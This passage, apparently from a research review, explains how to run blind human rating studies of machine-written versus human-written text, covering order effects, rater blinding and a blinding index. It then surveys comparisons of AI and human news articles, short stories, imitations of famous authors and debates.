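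Researchers then shuffle the texts, partly because raters get tired. Loth, Kappes and Pahl (2026), in *Can Humans Tell?*, found that readers judging news articles became less accurate after about 30 in a row. If the human articles all came last, raters would be tired when they reached them. It also helps to avoid showing a rater both the human and machine versions of the same story, so that nobody can identify one by comparing it with the other. Bogaert, Descampe and colleagues (2022), in *Automatic and Manual Detection of Generated News*, did this by giving each of 30 participants ten news items a week on ten different topics, with never more than one version of a story.

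In a pairwise comparison, raters may favor whichever text comes first, so each system's text should be on the left half the time. Liu and colleagues asked raters which of two texts by Llama 3.1 read more like a story. For one text, the researchers had switched off internal features that they associated with storytelling, and for the other, the same number of random features. The text without the storytelling features was on the left in 45 of the 90 pairs. *COWRITER* (Amar, Lieber and colleagues, 2026) compared documents that people had written using two AI writing assistants. The new assistant's document came first in 24 randomly chosen pairs out of 48.

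Showing each system's text on the left in half of its pairs can cancel the effect of position. Suppose raters would prefer system X's text 60 percent of the time if position had no effect, and that being on the left adds 10 percentage points while being on the right subtracts 10. X then wins 70 percent of its pairs on the left and 50 percent on the right. With 45 pairs each way, the average is the correct 60 percent. If X were on the left in 60 of the 90 pairs, it would win 63.3 percent. Tossing a coin for each pair usually gives close to an even split, but an exact split requires no extra ratings.

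Balancing presentation order across the whole set doesn't prevent order effects within any single pair. Liu and colleagues gave every rater the same sheet, so everyone saw a given pair in the same order. Reversing each pair for half the raters would have fixed this. Amar and colleagues used their 24–24 split for three automated judges. Five people also compared 30 pairs, reading Document A and then Document B. Human raters need the same protection from order effects as automated judges.

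Raters should also have had no part in building the system. Liu and colleagues' three raters were authors of the paper and knew the expected result. Switching off the storytelling features sometimes made the model reply with lines like "I don't know what to write about a disappearance", so a rater who knew the design could easily have guessed which text was which. The raters judged the text written with the features on to be more story-like in 87 percent of pairs. Two automated judges agreed with the raters' majority choice at least 96 percent of the time, which gives some reassurance that the difference was real.

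In Amar and colleagues' study, three of the five human raters had earlier been writers in the experiment. They skipped pairs containing their own work, but they had used both assistants and might have recognized either one's style. Ismayilzada and colleagues chose their expert raters better, using two psychology graduate students with creative-writing experience who had no other role in the study and didn't know its design.

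Finally, every rater should get the same written script covering what to score, what to ignore and when to call a tie. In their published script, Liu and colleagues sensibly told raters to ignore odd characters inside words, but they also said that "ties can be pretty common", which could encourage ties. The script should also forbid raters from consulting a chatbot. Chakrabarty and colleagues ran their raters' written reasons through detection software and excluded anyone who had used AI to write them.

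### Hiding the source or hiding the subject

A study can hide which texts a machine wrote, or it can also hide that a machine wrote any of them. Suppose raters read ten news articles, five by reporters and five by a model. In the first design, they know that a model wrote some of the articles but not which ones. In the second, they don't know that a model was involved.

If the researcher tells raters that some articles are machine-written but not which ones, raters can't mark down a particular article because of its label. But they may then look for signs of machine writing in every article, and may mark down a human reporter's article because its dull opening sounds like a chatbot.

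If the researcher doesn't mention machines, raters are more likely to read the articles as they would read a newspaper. They aren't prompted to look for signs of machine writing, though they may still recognize it. Because the researcher is withholding something raters might want to know, the researcher should tell them afterward. The researcher also can't ask who or what wrote the articles until all the scores are in, because the question reveals what the study is about.

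*IdeaTaste* (2026) hid only the source of each text. Researchers scored 192 research documents, half of them real papers and half proposals by AI agents. The scoring form also asked whether each document was real, AI-generated or impossible to tell. Because the split was even, raters could not do well on this question by always giving the same answer. Bogaert and colleagues also used an even split but did not tell participants, who could otherwise have identified the last few of the week's ten items by elimination.

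### Who can tell

Loth and colleagues collected 2,318 judgments from 1,054 people on news from six language models and found that readers could not reliably tell machine text from human text, even when the model was small enough to run on a laptop. People who said they knew the subject well tended to be more accurate. Each person made only about two judgments, so the results are weak evidence about any individual's ability.

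Teachers and specialists often do little better. In one study that *Is it Cake or is it AI?* reviews, 63 university lecturers judged excerpts in the style of German academic writing and recognized 57 percent of the machine texts and 64 percent of the human ones. In another, eight spine-surgery faculty members and fellows couldn't tell which personal statements AI had written. Training doesn't help much either. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* cites work in which training raised accuracy only to about 55 percent, though the machine text came from GPT-3, a 2020 model.

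Russell and colleagues found a group of people who could tell machine-written articles from human ones. They hired freelancers, all native English speakers, to read nonfiction articles of under 1,000 words from eight American publications, mixed with machine-written counterparts. For each article, a reader decided whether a person or a machine had written it, rated their confidence from 1 to 5, highlighted the passages that gave it away and explained the decision in a paragraph. The readers received no training and were not told which answers were wrong.

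The study began with five readers and 60 articles, half of them written by GPT-4o, a 2024 model. Four of the readers either didn't use language models or didn't use them for writing. They identified 56.7 percent of the machine articles and mislabeled about 52 percent of the human ones as machine-written, which is close to chance. Even so, their confidence averaged 4.03 out of 5. The fifth reader, who edited machine-written text every day, judged almost every article correctly.

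Russell and colleagues then recruited four more people with similar backgrounds. On the same 60 articles, the five experts identified 92.7 percent of the machine articles and mislabeled 3.3 percent of the human ones as machine-written. They then judged four more batches of 60, which included text from Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1-pro, GPT-4o articles that had been paraphrased once, and o1-pro articles written with instructions to avoid the signs of machine writing the experts had listed. The experts' majority vote was wrong on one of the 300 articles.

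The experts' explanations show what they were looking for:

| Clue | Share of explanations mentioning it | What the experts associated with machine text |
|---|---|---|
| Vocabulary | 53.1% | Overused words, such as "testament" and "crucial" |
| Sentence structure | 35.9% | Stock patterns, such as "not only … but also" and lists of exactly three things |
| Grammar and punctuation | 24.8% | Flawless grammar, where people make small slips |
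| Originality | 23.7% | Safe writing with no surprises or humor |
| Quotations | 22.3% | Speakers who all sound like the article |
| Clarity | 19.5% | Too much explanation and irrelevant detail |

One expert noticed that the models kept reusing the same names. The name Emily or Sarah appeared in 63.3 percent of the GPT-4o articles and 70 percent of the Claude ones. The non-experts were wrong to take any fancy word as a sign of a machine and to expect people to write more grammatically than machines do.

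Five people are too few to show how common this skill is, and Russell and colleagues built the group around one outstanding reader. The experts were also less consistent individually than as a majority vote. One of them caught at least 86.7 percent of the machine articles in each of the first three batches, but only 16.7 percent of the o1-pro articles and none of those written to avoid detection. This reader had treated contractions and slang as signs of a human writer, and o1-pro used both.

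The models in that study are two years old, and the best evidence on current ones comes from software detectors rather than human raters. In *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author*, Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) gave language models one text at a time and asked whether a person or an AI had written it. Gemini 4 Carbon caught 97 percent of fully machine-written texts and wrongly flagged one of 9,687 human texts. Accuracy was at most 3.4 percent lower on 200 stories that appeared after the models' training data ended, so the models weren't just remembering the answers. Replacing every year with "2026" in 190 dated documents barely changed their verdicts, so they weren't relying on dates.

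On a sample of 860 documents, GPT-4o identified who wrote the prose with 55 percent accuracy and Claude Fable 5.2 with 94 percent. Machine prose therefore still has recognizable signs, which a person who reads a lot of it might learn. It also follows that a rater who pastes a text into a chatbot is no longer blind, and that researchers can't blind a strong automated judge by removing the labels.

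Whether a rating study is blind in practice depends on its raters. Crowd workers who seldom use chatbots for writing probably can't tell which text is machine-generated. Professional writers and editors who use chatbots every day may be able to, which could partly explain why the experts in Chakrabarty and colleagues' study favored human passages so much more than the general readers did.

### A blinding index

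Clinical trials have the same problem. Patients who work out that they are taking the real drug may feel better for that reason alone, so trial staff often ask them to guess which treatment they got. Researchers commonly summarize the guesses with an index that the statistician Heejung Bang and colleagues proposed in 2004. To apply it to text, researchers can ask raters one question after all the scoring, about whether a person or a machine wrote the text. Raters can answer "person", "machine" or "cannot tell".

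For each source, the index is:

blinding index = (C − W) / N

C is the number of raters who guessed correctly, W is the number who guessed wrongly, and N is the total, including those who could not tell. Random guessing would produce an index of 0. An index of 1 means everyone guessed right, and −1 means everyone guessed wrong.

Suppose 50 raters score a machine-written article and 50 others score a human-written one. In the first group, 28 guess "machine", 12 guess "person" and 10 cannot tell, so the index is (28 − 12) / 50 = 0.32. In the second group, 24 guess "person", 16 guess "machine" and 10 cannot tell, so the index is (24 − 16) / 50 = 0.16.

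The standard error of each index is the square root of ((C + W)/N − index²)/N, which gives 95 percent ranges of about 0.09 to 0.55 for the machine's article and −0.08 to 0.40 for the human's. Raters probably recognized the machine's article more often than chance, but it is less clear whether they recognized the human's, because that range includes zero. The formula assumes independent guesses, so if each rater judges many texts, the true ranges are wider.

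Plain accuracy is harder to interpret because it depends on whether undecided raters are counted. On the machine-written article, 56 percent of all raters were right, compared with 70 percent of those who made a guess. *Blinded Multi-Rater Comparative Evaluation of a Large Language Model and Clinician-Authored Responses* (2026), in which clinicians scored answers to diabetes questions, sensibly reports each rater's accuracy both with and without undecided responses.

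Researchers need to calculate the index separately for each source, because raters may lean toward one answer. Suppose 50 raters read one article by a machine and one by a person, and for each article 30 guess "machine", 10 guess "person" and 10 cannot tell. The index would be 0.40 for the machine's article and −0.40 for the person's. These raters cannot tell the articles apart and tend to guess "machine" for both. In *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026), five raters judged college application essays, half of them written by AI. Most could tell the two kinds apart to some degree, but one rated nearly every essay "moderately likely human", which would give that rater an index close to 1 for the human essays and close to −1 for the AI ones.

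In Russell and colleagues' first batch, the experts' index comes to 0.85 for machine articles and 0.93 for human ones, so they were hardly blind at all. The non-experts' index is 0.13 for machine articles and −0.04 for human ones. The index can also be clearly negative, as it is for the AI poems in *Beauty Is Human* (2026). Readers who had been told nothing about the source scored ten poems and then said whether a person or an AI had written each. They took 61 percent of the AI poems for human work, which gives an index of −0.22, and 55 percent of the human poems, which gives 0.10.

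A negative index doesn't mean the blinding worked, because those readers still had beliefs about who wrote the poems, and wrong beliefs can affect scores as much as right ones.

### Scores sorted by guess

Researchers should therefore report scores both by who wrote the text and by who raters guessed wrote it. The table adds invented scores, on a scale of 1 to 5, to the example with 100 raters.

| Article | Guessed "machine" | Guessed "person" | Could not tell | All raters |
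|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machine-written | 3.4 (28 raters) | 4.2 (12 raters) | 3.8 (10 raters) | 3.67 |
| Human-written | 3.2 (16 raters) | 4.0 (24 raters) | 3.6 (10 raters) | 3.66 |

The two articles have the same overall rating. But within each group of raters who made the same guess about the author, the machine's article scored 0.2 points higher. On both articles, raters who guessed "machine" gave 0.8 points less than those who guessed "person". There are two quite different explanations for this.

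Raters may have marked an article down when they thought a machine had written it. The machine's article would then have lost more, because more raters suspected it. Without that penalty, it would have scored 0.2 higher than the other article instead of tying.

Low scores may instead cause suspicion, with raters concluding that a machine wrote an article because they disliked it. In that case the tie is correct, and sorting by guess creates the 0.2 lead. The machine's article has more telltale signs than the human's, so a rater has to like it a lot to take it for a person's work, and has to dislike the human's article a lot to take it for a machine's. Sorting therefore puts the raters who most liked the machine's article in the "person" column and those who most disliked the human's article in the "machine" column.

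The evidence suggests that readers use quality as a clue to who wrote a text. In *Beauty Is Human*, each extra point on a seven-point quality scale made a reader 11.5 percentage points more likely to say that a person wrote the poem. This compares readers' opinions of the same poem, so it can't be due to some poems being better than others. Readers scored the AI poems higher than the human ones, at 5.30 against 4.18, so assuming that better poems were human misled them and helps explain why they did worse than chance. *AI-Generated Slides* (2026) found a similar pattern with lecture slides. Students gave the AI-made and human-made slides the same median score and couldn't tell them apart, but they tended to guess "AI" for the slides they liked less, with a weak correlation of −0.28.

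Even when readers guess who wrote a poem only after scoring it, their suspicions can still affect the score, because they may begin to suspect AI while reading. The poems that readers took for human work scored 0.89 points higher than those they took for AI work, about as large a difference as an explicit author label makes.

A rater's score and guess about authorship can also have a common cause. The experts' clues in Russell and colleagues' study included originality and clarity, which raters often score. A rater who finds an essay unoriginal may give it a low originality score and also guess that a machine wrote it, without either judgment influencing the other.

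Discarding the raters who guessed correctly doesn't fix a failed blinding, because it selects raters by their guesses and can create the same false lead as in the table. A better check is to have a separate panel guess the source of each text. Its guesses can't depend on the first panel's likes and dislikes, so researchers can see whether the machine texts that are easiest to spot also get lower scores. If they do, those texts may simply be worse. To separate the effect of a rater's belief about the author from the effect of the text's quality, researchers have to keep the text the same and assign the author label at random.

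## Blind comparisons of news articles and stories

In blind comparisons, readers have rated machine-generated news above, level with and below news written by journalists. In one experiment, trained writers preferred human passages under a first set of conditions and machine-generated passages under a second. Most of these conflicting results come from how researchers set up the comparison, above all whose work they used as the human baseline.

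### News articles

Newsrooms were automating formulaic stories, such as sports results and financial reports, years before ChatGPT. According to the literature review in *Willingness to Read AI-Generated News Is Not Driven by Their Perceived Quality* (Gilardi, Di Lorenzo and colleagues, 2025), early experiments found that readers preferred human-written articles, while studies from around 2020 found few differences.

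Their own experiment is the most careful of the news comparisons. They preregistered their hypotheses and analysis plan, then ran the experiment in May 2024 with 599 adults from German-speaking Switzerland. The human texts were articles on Swiss politics from the website of SRF, the public broadcaster. The "AI-assisted" texts were whole SRF articles that ChatGPT rewrote without dropping any information. The "AI-generated" texts were short articles that ChatGPT wrote in SRF's style from only the title and opening summary of an SRF article. There were ten articles of each kind.

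Each participant read two articles of the same kind, both of which stopped at 150 words, and scored each one from 1 to 5 on 13 adjectives, such as "clear", "lively" and "fair". Gilardi and colleagues combined the adjectives into three dimensions.

| Dimension | Journalists | AI-assisted | AI-generated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credibility | 3.39 | 3.37 | 3.38 |
| Expertise | 3.56 | 3.63 | 3.62 |
| Readability | 3.15 | 3.14 | 3.19 |

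Gilardi and colleagues conclude that readers saw no difference in quality. Their estimates don't prove that there was none, but they are precise enough to rule out a large one. For the AI-generated articles, their regression gives 95 percent ranges for the gap of about −0.06 to 0.21 on expertise, −0.09 to 0.18 on readability and −0.13 to 0.11 on credibility. The true gap on each is therefore unlikely to be much more than a fifth of a point in either direction.

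The credibility score averages ratings for "biased", "fair" and "objective", none of which measures whether the article is true. ChatGPT saw only a title and a summary, so it must have taken any further detail from its general knowledge or made it up, and the participants had no way to check.

Participants scored the quality of their articles before learning who had written them. Once told, they rated their willingness to continue reading, which averaged 2.48 for people who had read journalists' articles, 3.08 for the AI-assisted group and 3.18 for the AI-generated group. Gilardi and colleagues suggest that people were curious about AI. The groups had read different texts, which could also explain the difference, but their matching quality scores make curiosity more likely. This curiosity didn't extend to future AI news, which all three groups were equally reluctant to read, with averages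 between 2.34 and 2.46.

*Human-made news vs AI-generated news* (Baptista, Rivas-de-Roca and colleagues, 2025) reports a larger gap among 444 journalism students, 345 in Spain and 99 in Portugal. The students thought they were judging the quality of online news and did not know that AI was involved. Each read two articles on each of four events (an accident, a crime, a celebrity story and a cultural story), one from a newspaper and one from ChatGPT, with the same layout and photograph. On a seven-point scale, the students rated ChatGPT's articles 4.85 on average and the journalists' 4.30.

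Baptista and colleagues deliberately used a weak human baseline, taking the articles from two sensationalist outlets, *Correio da Manhã* and *OKdiario*, because they assumed AI could most easily replace low-quality journalism. They acknowledge that this may have lowered the journalists' scores. The students scored the journalists lowest on punctuation, at 4.03, and a more careful newspaper would probably have scored higher.

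ChatGPT's largest advantage over the journalists was for presenting facts consistently and accurately (4.87 to 4.16), but it wrote each story from about six keywords. For a story about a work accident, the keywords also gave a man aged 40, the town of Santa Maria da Feira, a forklift and Friday. ChatGPT's headline placed the accident at a cork company, a detail not in the keywords. It also scored higher for its use of sources, although it had interviewed nobody, so the students were judging how factual and well sourced the articles looked.

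The design has two other weaknesses. All of ChatGPT's articles appeared under the name of one invented newspaper and all of the journalists' under another, so a student who liked one article may have rated the next one from the same paper higher. Also, each country's students read only four pairs of articles. The 444 raters make the averages for those articles precise, but four pairs are too few to show much about articles in general. The Portuguese students' scores for the celebrity story, for example, were 4.50 for ChatGPT and 4.51 for the journalist, but they come from a single pair.

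Baptista and colleagues also conclude that the students struggle to tell AI news from human news, but quality scores can't show this.

Automated articles did worse than those by journalists in *Too many numbers and worse word choice*, a study in the journal *Journalism* that co-author Neil Thurman summarizes on his website. The researchers matched 12 automated articles with 12 that journalists wrote without automation. Both articles in a pair used the same data, took the same angle and covered the same place. Topics included crime, the economy and public health, and readers saw only articles relevant to where they lived. *AI News Articles Harder to Read than Human Journalism* (Lennon, 2024) gives the sample as 3,135 British readers of online news. Each reader rated one article, so the average article had about 130 raters.

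Readers found the automated articles significantly harder to understand, even though journalists had edited them before publication. Readers also rated these articles lower for word choice and how they handled numbers, which may partly explain the difference. They saw no significant difference in writing style or in the length of sentences and paragraphs. In a statement from City St George's, University of London, one of the researchers advises newsrooms to use fewer numbers, explain difficult words and help readers picture the story.

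In a related conference paper, *Audience Reception of News Articles Made with Various Levels of Automation*, Stalph, Thäsler-Kordonouri and Thurman (2023) found that manually written articles were easier to understand than automated ones, whether or not a journalist had edited the automated versions. But readers did not like the manually written articles significantly more, and the articles provoked feelings of similar strength. Asking readers only for an overall opinion would have missed the difference in how easy the articles were to understand.

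These results may not apply to chatbots. Lennon and MediaPost's *Copy Written By Journalists Is Easier To Understand Than AI-Driven Content* call the articles AI-generated, but the study's title refers to "data-driven news articles produced with automation", a practice that newsrooms adopted before chatbots existed. The study is better evidence of how well automation turns a table of statistics into a local story than of how well a language model writes.

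In *Disinformation Capabilities of Large Language Models*, Vykopal, Pikuliak and colleagues (2023) had ten models write news articles supporting 20 false claims, such as that planes spray chemtrails. Two members of the research team scored each of 840 articles from seven of the models, without a human baseline. They used a five-point scale for six questions about whether the text was coherent, looked like a news article, agreed or disagreed with the false claim, and offered new arguments for or against it.

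Vykopal and colleagues conclude that language models can write convincing disinformation. In their scores, Vicuna and the largest version of GPT-3 produced it most readily and capably. But they scored no human articles and used no outside readers, so the study can't show whether the machine articles were as convincing as a propagandist's. Some scores also partly reflect refusals. Falcon scored badly on looking like a news article, partly because it often refused to write one and gave a disclaimer instead.

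### Short stories

GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, was the first model to match human writers in at least some blind story ratings. *The Next Chapter* (Xie, Cohn and Lau, 2023) reports a 2022 comparison of GPT-3 with human texts from three public datasets: five-sentence everyday stories, fiction written from prompts, and CNN news stories. Three crowd workers scored each text from 1 to 5 on fluency, coherence, relatedness to the prompt, logicality and interestingness. Fifteen university volunteers then rated new texts in the same way.

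On the five-sentence stories, the crowd workers rated the human versions slightly higher on every dimension except fluency, but none of the differences was statistically significant. The volunteers rated GPT-3 higher on all five dimensions, significantly so on three. On the prompted fiction, both groups rated GPT-3 clearly higher.

That win is partly due to how Xie and colleagues prepared the texts. They cut the human fiction to its first ten sentences, which left many stories without an ending, and they say that raters inevitably marked these down. Among the crowd workers, the largest gap was on relatedness to the prompt, where GPT-3 scored 4.28 and the human stories 3.05. A story that takes a page to reach the point of the prompt would score much lower on relatedness after such a cut.

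The CNN comparison had the opposite problem with length. The human articles averaged about 500 words, but GPT-3 could not produce more than about 150, and Xie and colleagues think its short articles may have scored better because they were easier to read. The scores also made GPT-3 look more inventive than it was. When Xie and colleagues checked ten of its news stories by hand, they found that seven retold real events with most of the details intact. Raters who saw only the story had no reason to mark it down for that.

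*I, ChatGPT*, a later study by Appel, Malecki and colleagues (2025), avoided most of these problems by giving students and a model the same task. The researchers asked 100 German undergraduates to write a story that was "as entertaining as possible", each on a different topic, such as a creative saleswoman. The students had 50 minutes, a limit of 400 words and no internet connection. In September 2023, GPT-3.5 received the same topics and word limit. The researchers then randomly assigned 380 online readers to one story each and did not mention AI until the readers had finished scoring.

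The main dimension was transportation, the feeling of being absorbed in a story's world. The readers scored it on five items, such as "I was mentally involved in the narrative while reading it." All the scales ran from 1 to 7.

| Dimension | Students' stories | GPT-3.5's stories |
|---|---|---|
| Transportation | 4.90 | 4.65 |
| Enjoyment | 4.89 | 4.94 |
| Appreciation (for example, "thought provoking") | 3.59 | 3.59 |
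| Novelty | 3.99 | 4.08 |
| Seems to be by a professional writer | 3.34 | 3.28 |

Only the gap in transportation was statistically significant, with a p-value of 0.042. When researchers test five dimensions, a result this close to the usual cutoff of 0.05 could easily be chance. The finding is plausible but needs to be replicated.

Appel and colleagues attribute the gap to pronouns. Personal pronouns made up 11.4 percent of the words in the students' stories and 8.9 percent in GPT-3.5's. First-person words such as "I" and "my" made up 2.8 percent and 0.2 percent respectively, which suggests that GPT-3.5 hardly ever wrote first-person stories. Stories with more pronouns were more absorbing, and pronouns statistically accounted for most of the gap. This doesn't show that adding pronouns would make a story more absorbing, because first-person stories differ from others in many ways. The students'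 stories were also about 90 words longer on average, but length did not explain the gap.

Appel and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Raffloer and Green in which readers enjoyed AI-written romance and science fiction stories more than those by graduate students.

In *Retell, Reward, Repeat* (January 2026), three blind raters put the human stories first on every dimension. The task was to rewrite the ending of a five-sentence story to fit a change in one event. In one story, Kimmy lands in Paris on a school trip and enjoys the museums. In the changed version, her plane crashes and everyone dies. The human ending has her parents planning her funeral, while an ending from Llama, a Meta model that anyone can download, reports the crash a second time.

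The raters scored four endings for each of 50 stories, one written by a crowd worker and three by small models. They judged whether each story was logical, whether its events connected, and whether it kept all the stages of the original plot. They also marked the plot stages, such as a disruption or an attempt to put things right, and the number of stages gave a fourth score. They were told to ignore style, so the study is a good test of cause and effect but hardly tests prose, which language models usually do well.

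Several choices may have widened the gap. The researchers picked the 50 stories, out of 3,000, for which the three models' endings differed most from one another, which may have favored stories that at least one model got badly wrong. The models had only 7 or 8 billion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training, and the leading commercial models of the time were far more capable. The raters were also co-authors on the paper, and one of them had prepared the stories and trained the models, so this rater may have recognized the models' habits even with the sources hidden.

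The study also gives a reason to think the gap isn't permanent. After further training that rewarded complete plots, one of the small models scored 4.90 out of 5 for its plot stages on a larger set of stories, compared with 4.72 for the human endings. The human endings still scored higher on the combined measure of logic, connection and completeness, at 2.81 out of 3 compared with 2.43. An automated judge gave all of these scores, so they are weaker evidence than the blind human ratings.

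### Imitations of famous authors

In the experiment by Chakrabarty and colleagues, graduate writing students and models imitated celebrated authors. It is the most informative of the fiction studies because they kept the human passages the same and changed how the models learned to write. Readers chose the better-written passage in each pair. They also judged stylistic fidelity, meaning how well a passage captured the author's style, and for this they were shown a passage by the real author.

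In the first condition, the models had the same instructions as the students: 20 sample passages, a description of the author's style and an outline of what to write. As described earlier, the expert raters in this condition preferred the human passages for writing quality, while the general readers preferred the machine's. On fidelity, the experts again strongly preferred the human passages, and the general readers had no significant preference.

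In the second condition, Chakrabarty and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o, which means they trained the existing model further on a narrower set of texts. They bought the complete works of 30 of the authors, all living, as e-books and cut them into passages of 250 to 650 words. GPT-4o described what happened in each passage. They then trained a separate copy of GPT-4o for each author to turn the descriptions back into that author's prose. They left the passages that the students had imitated out of the training material so that the models could not memorize them.

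Both groups of readers now preferred the machine. The table shows the estimated share of comparisons that the fine-tuned models won.

| Dimension | Expert readers | General readers |
|---|---|---|
| Stylistic fidelity | 74% | 80% |
| Writing quality | 58% | 70% |

Chakrabarty and colleagues mainly report these results as odds ratios, which make the differences look much larger. On fidelity, the ratio is 8.16 for the experts and 16.65 for the general readers. The ratio is the machine's odds of winning divided by the human writer's, so 8.16 doesn't mean that the machine won about eight times for every loss. If the machine wins 74 percent of comparisons, its odds are 74 to 26, or 2.85, and the human writer's are 26 to 74, or 0.35. Dividing 2.85 by 0.35 gives about 8.1, which is the square of the machine's odds.

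By the same arithmetic, the experts' odds ratio of nearly eight to one in favor of human writing in the first condition means close to three wins for every loss. *Can Good Writing Be Generative?* reports a stronger preference, with human writing chosen in 82.7 percent of pairs, or nearly five wins for every loss. The experts clearly preferred the human passages by either figure.

That paper reports that the experts chose the machine's text in 62 percent of pairs after fine-tuning, and that a separate group of 131 lay judges preferred the machine's text throughout. The 28 expert judges, the 50 authors and the writing task appear to be the same, so the paper is not independent confirmation.

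Fine-tuning seems to have worked partly by removing recognizable habits of machine prose. Detection software flagged nearly all the passages from the first condition but only 3 percent of the fine-tuned ones. In the first condition, the higher a passage scored as machine-like, the less often the experts chose it, and clichés explained about a sixth of this effect. Both links weakened greatly after fine-tuning.

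This makes the reversal harder to interpret. If the experts had recognized many of the machine passages in the first condition, the change in their preference could reflect better writing, better blinding or both. Chakrabarty and colleagues did not test how readers would choose if they knew which passage was the machine's.

The contest was also uneven after fine-tuning, because the models had been trained on an author's complete works, while the students had only 20 samples and whatever they had already read. This makes it a less fair test of who writes better, though it is still a fair test of what a publisher could buy. Imitating another author while following an outline is an unusual assignment, and the experiment can't show how the students' own fiction would have compared.

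Fine-tuned models won more than half of the quality comparisons for 28 of the 30 authors. But each model wrote only one passage, so the result for any single author depends on a few hundred words.

The researchers interviewed 21 of the writers after telling them that they had sometimes chosen AI passages. Some questioned their own criteria for good writing, and others began to define good writing by the writer's process and intention. Blind raters cannot assess process or intention because they see only the finished text.

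### Public votes

The fantasy novelist Mark Lawrence posted eight stories of about 350 words on his blog. AI wrote four, and Lawrence and three other novelists, including Robin Hobb, wrote the rest. He asked readers to rate each story and to say whether a person or an AI had written it. According to PC Gamer's *Oh great, readers preferred AI-written short stories*, 964 people voted. The AI stories had the higher average rating, and one of them came first overall. As a group, the voters identified the source of three stories correctly, got three wrong and were undecided on two.

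Eight stories, four by AI and four by humans, are a small sample for comparing AI fiction with human fiction. One unusually good or bad story can determine which side has the higher average. PC Gamer notes that 964 voters are not a small sample, but even ten times as many would not solve this problem.

The vote is weaker evidence than the experiments for other reasons too. The voters chose to take a quiz on a novelist's blog and may not resemble other readers. They also knew that some of the stories were machine-written, so suspicion could have affected their ratings. Lawrence himself points out that the human authors are all novelists who probably aren't at their best in very short fiction, and that AI is most likely to succeed with short pieces.

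Chakrabarty and colleagues cite a *New York Times* quiz in which more than 86,000 readers compared AI and human passages, and 54 percent preferred the AI's. The large sample makes this a very precise measure of those readers' preferences for those passages, but it doesn't correct for who took the quiz or which passages the newspaper chose.

### Why the results conflict

Setting the experiments side by side makes the differences between them easier to see.

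| Study | Human writers | Machine writer | Raters | Result for the machine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gilardi and colleagues | Public broadcaster's journalists | ChatGPT, 2024 | Swiss adults | Level |
| Baptista and colleagues | Sensationalist newspapers | ChatGPT, 2023 | Journalism students | Higher |
| *Too many numbers* | Journalists using the same data | Newsroom automation | British news readers | Harder to understand |
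| Xie and colleagues | Writers in three public datasets | GPT-3 | Crowd workers and university volunteers | Level or higher |
| Appel and colleagues | Undergraduates | GPT-3.5 | Online readers | Level, slightly less absorbing |
| *Retell, Reward, Repeat* | Crowd workers | Three small models | Three of the paper's authors | Lower |
| Chakrabarty and colleagues, instructions only | Graduate writing students | GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Pro | Trained writers and general readers | Lower with trained writers, higher on quality with general readers |
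| Chakrabarty and colleagues, fine-tuned | Graduate writing students | GPT-4o | Trained writers and general readers | Higher |

The choice of human baseline explains much of the conflict between the news studies. ChatGPT's articles were rated about as good as a public broadcaster's in one study and better than those of two sensationalist newspapers in the other, which is roughly what one would expect if their quality was similar in both. Articles by a newspaper's best reporters might have beaten ChatGPT's. The results could differ in this way even if readers in both studies agreed about what good news writing is.

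The human baseline can't explain every result, because crowd workers beat the models in the retelling study while graduate writing students lost to fine-tuned models. Differences in the models and tasks explain that contrast. The retelling study used small models on a puzzle about cause and effect. Chakrabarty and colleagues used larger models on a task that requires sensitivity to style, then trained one of them for that task. Their experiment is the best evidence here that a model's preparation can reverse a result, because the human passages stayed the same. The comparison isn't exact, though, since the fine-tuned models covered 30 authors and the instructed models covered 50.

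In Gilardi and colleagues' experiment, readers rated ChatGPT's articles no higher when it had the whole original article to rewrite than when it had only the title and summary. Having all the facts should have made its articles more accurate, but readers who could not see those facts had no reason to rate the articles higher.

Unequal lengths can distort a comparison, as they may have done when raters compared GPT-3's 150-word texts with CNN's 500-word stories. Short texts may also favor machines, because a model has little opportunity to contradict itself or lose track of the plot in a 150-word excerpt or a five-sentence story. The CNN stories were the longest texts in any of these studies, so the results are weak evidence about magazine features, novellas or investigative reports.

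The choice of raters mattered most in Chakrabarty and colleagues' first condition, where experts and general readers chose differently between the same passages. Results also depend on what raters are asked. Appel and colleagues' readers found the students' stories slightly more absorbing but no more enjoyable, and Stalph and colleagues' readers understood the human-written articles better but didn't like them more. A study of enjoyment and a study of absorption can have opposite results without contradicting each other.

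The models in these studies are also old. Apart from the small models in the retelling study, the newest are GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, all from 2024. A model from late 2026 would probably write better news and fiction from instructions alone, so the experts' preference for human passages may have shrunk or disappeared. The students' small lead over GPT-3.5 is even less likely to have lasted.

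## Blind comparisons of arguments, debates and essays

A debate is a harder test than a news article or a five-sentence story because each side has to answer an opponent over several turns. In *This House Debates AI*, Belluzzo, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) ran 100 debates between 20 experienced human debaters and Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta released in 2024. Each debate lasted six turns and followed the Oxford format, in which one side defends a motion and the other attacks it. Five raters judged each debate with the names removed, choosing a winner and giving scores from 0 to 100 on 11 dimensions.

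The model won 51.2 percent of the time. Its average score placed it sixth among the 21 debaters. It generally scored higher than the humans on presentation, which included clarity, confidence and formality. The model and the humans scored similarly on most dimensions of substance, including convincingness, evidence and originality.

A win rate over 100 debates would be a whole-number percentage, so 51.2 percent is presumably the share of individual rater verdicts that the model won, 256 out of 500. If those verdicts were independent, the 95 percent confidence interval would be about 47 to 56 percent. Raters of the same debate saw the same performance, so the true interval is wider. If they always agreed, it would be about 41 to 61 percent. The model could therefore be slightly worse than the average experienced debater or clearly better.

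The ranking is harder to interpret because the model outscored 15 of the 20 humans but won only about half the time. This may be because the ranking averages many dimensions and so gives formality as much weight as convincingness, while a rater choosing a winner can ignore formality. The five debaters above the model may also have won most of their debates against it. Each human took part in only about five debates, so luck probably decided some of the places near the top.

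### Newer models and other debates

Llama 3.1 is now far behind the best models, and a current model would probably win more often. The closest study to a repeat with newer models uses written transcripts. *Value-Rich, Differently Organized* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) took 60 topics from a collection of Chinese competitive debates and paired a real debate on each topic with debates generated by GPT-5.4, DeepSeek-V3.2 and three other systems, matched for turn structure and approximate length. The systems wrote both sides, so none of them debated a human.

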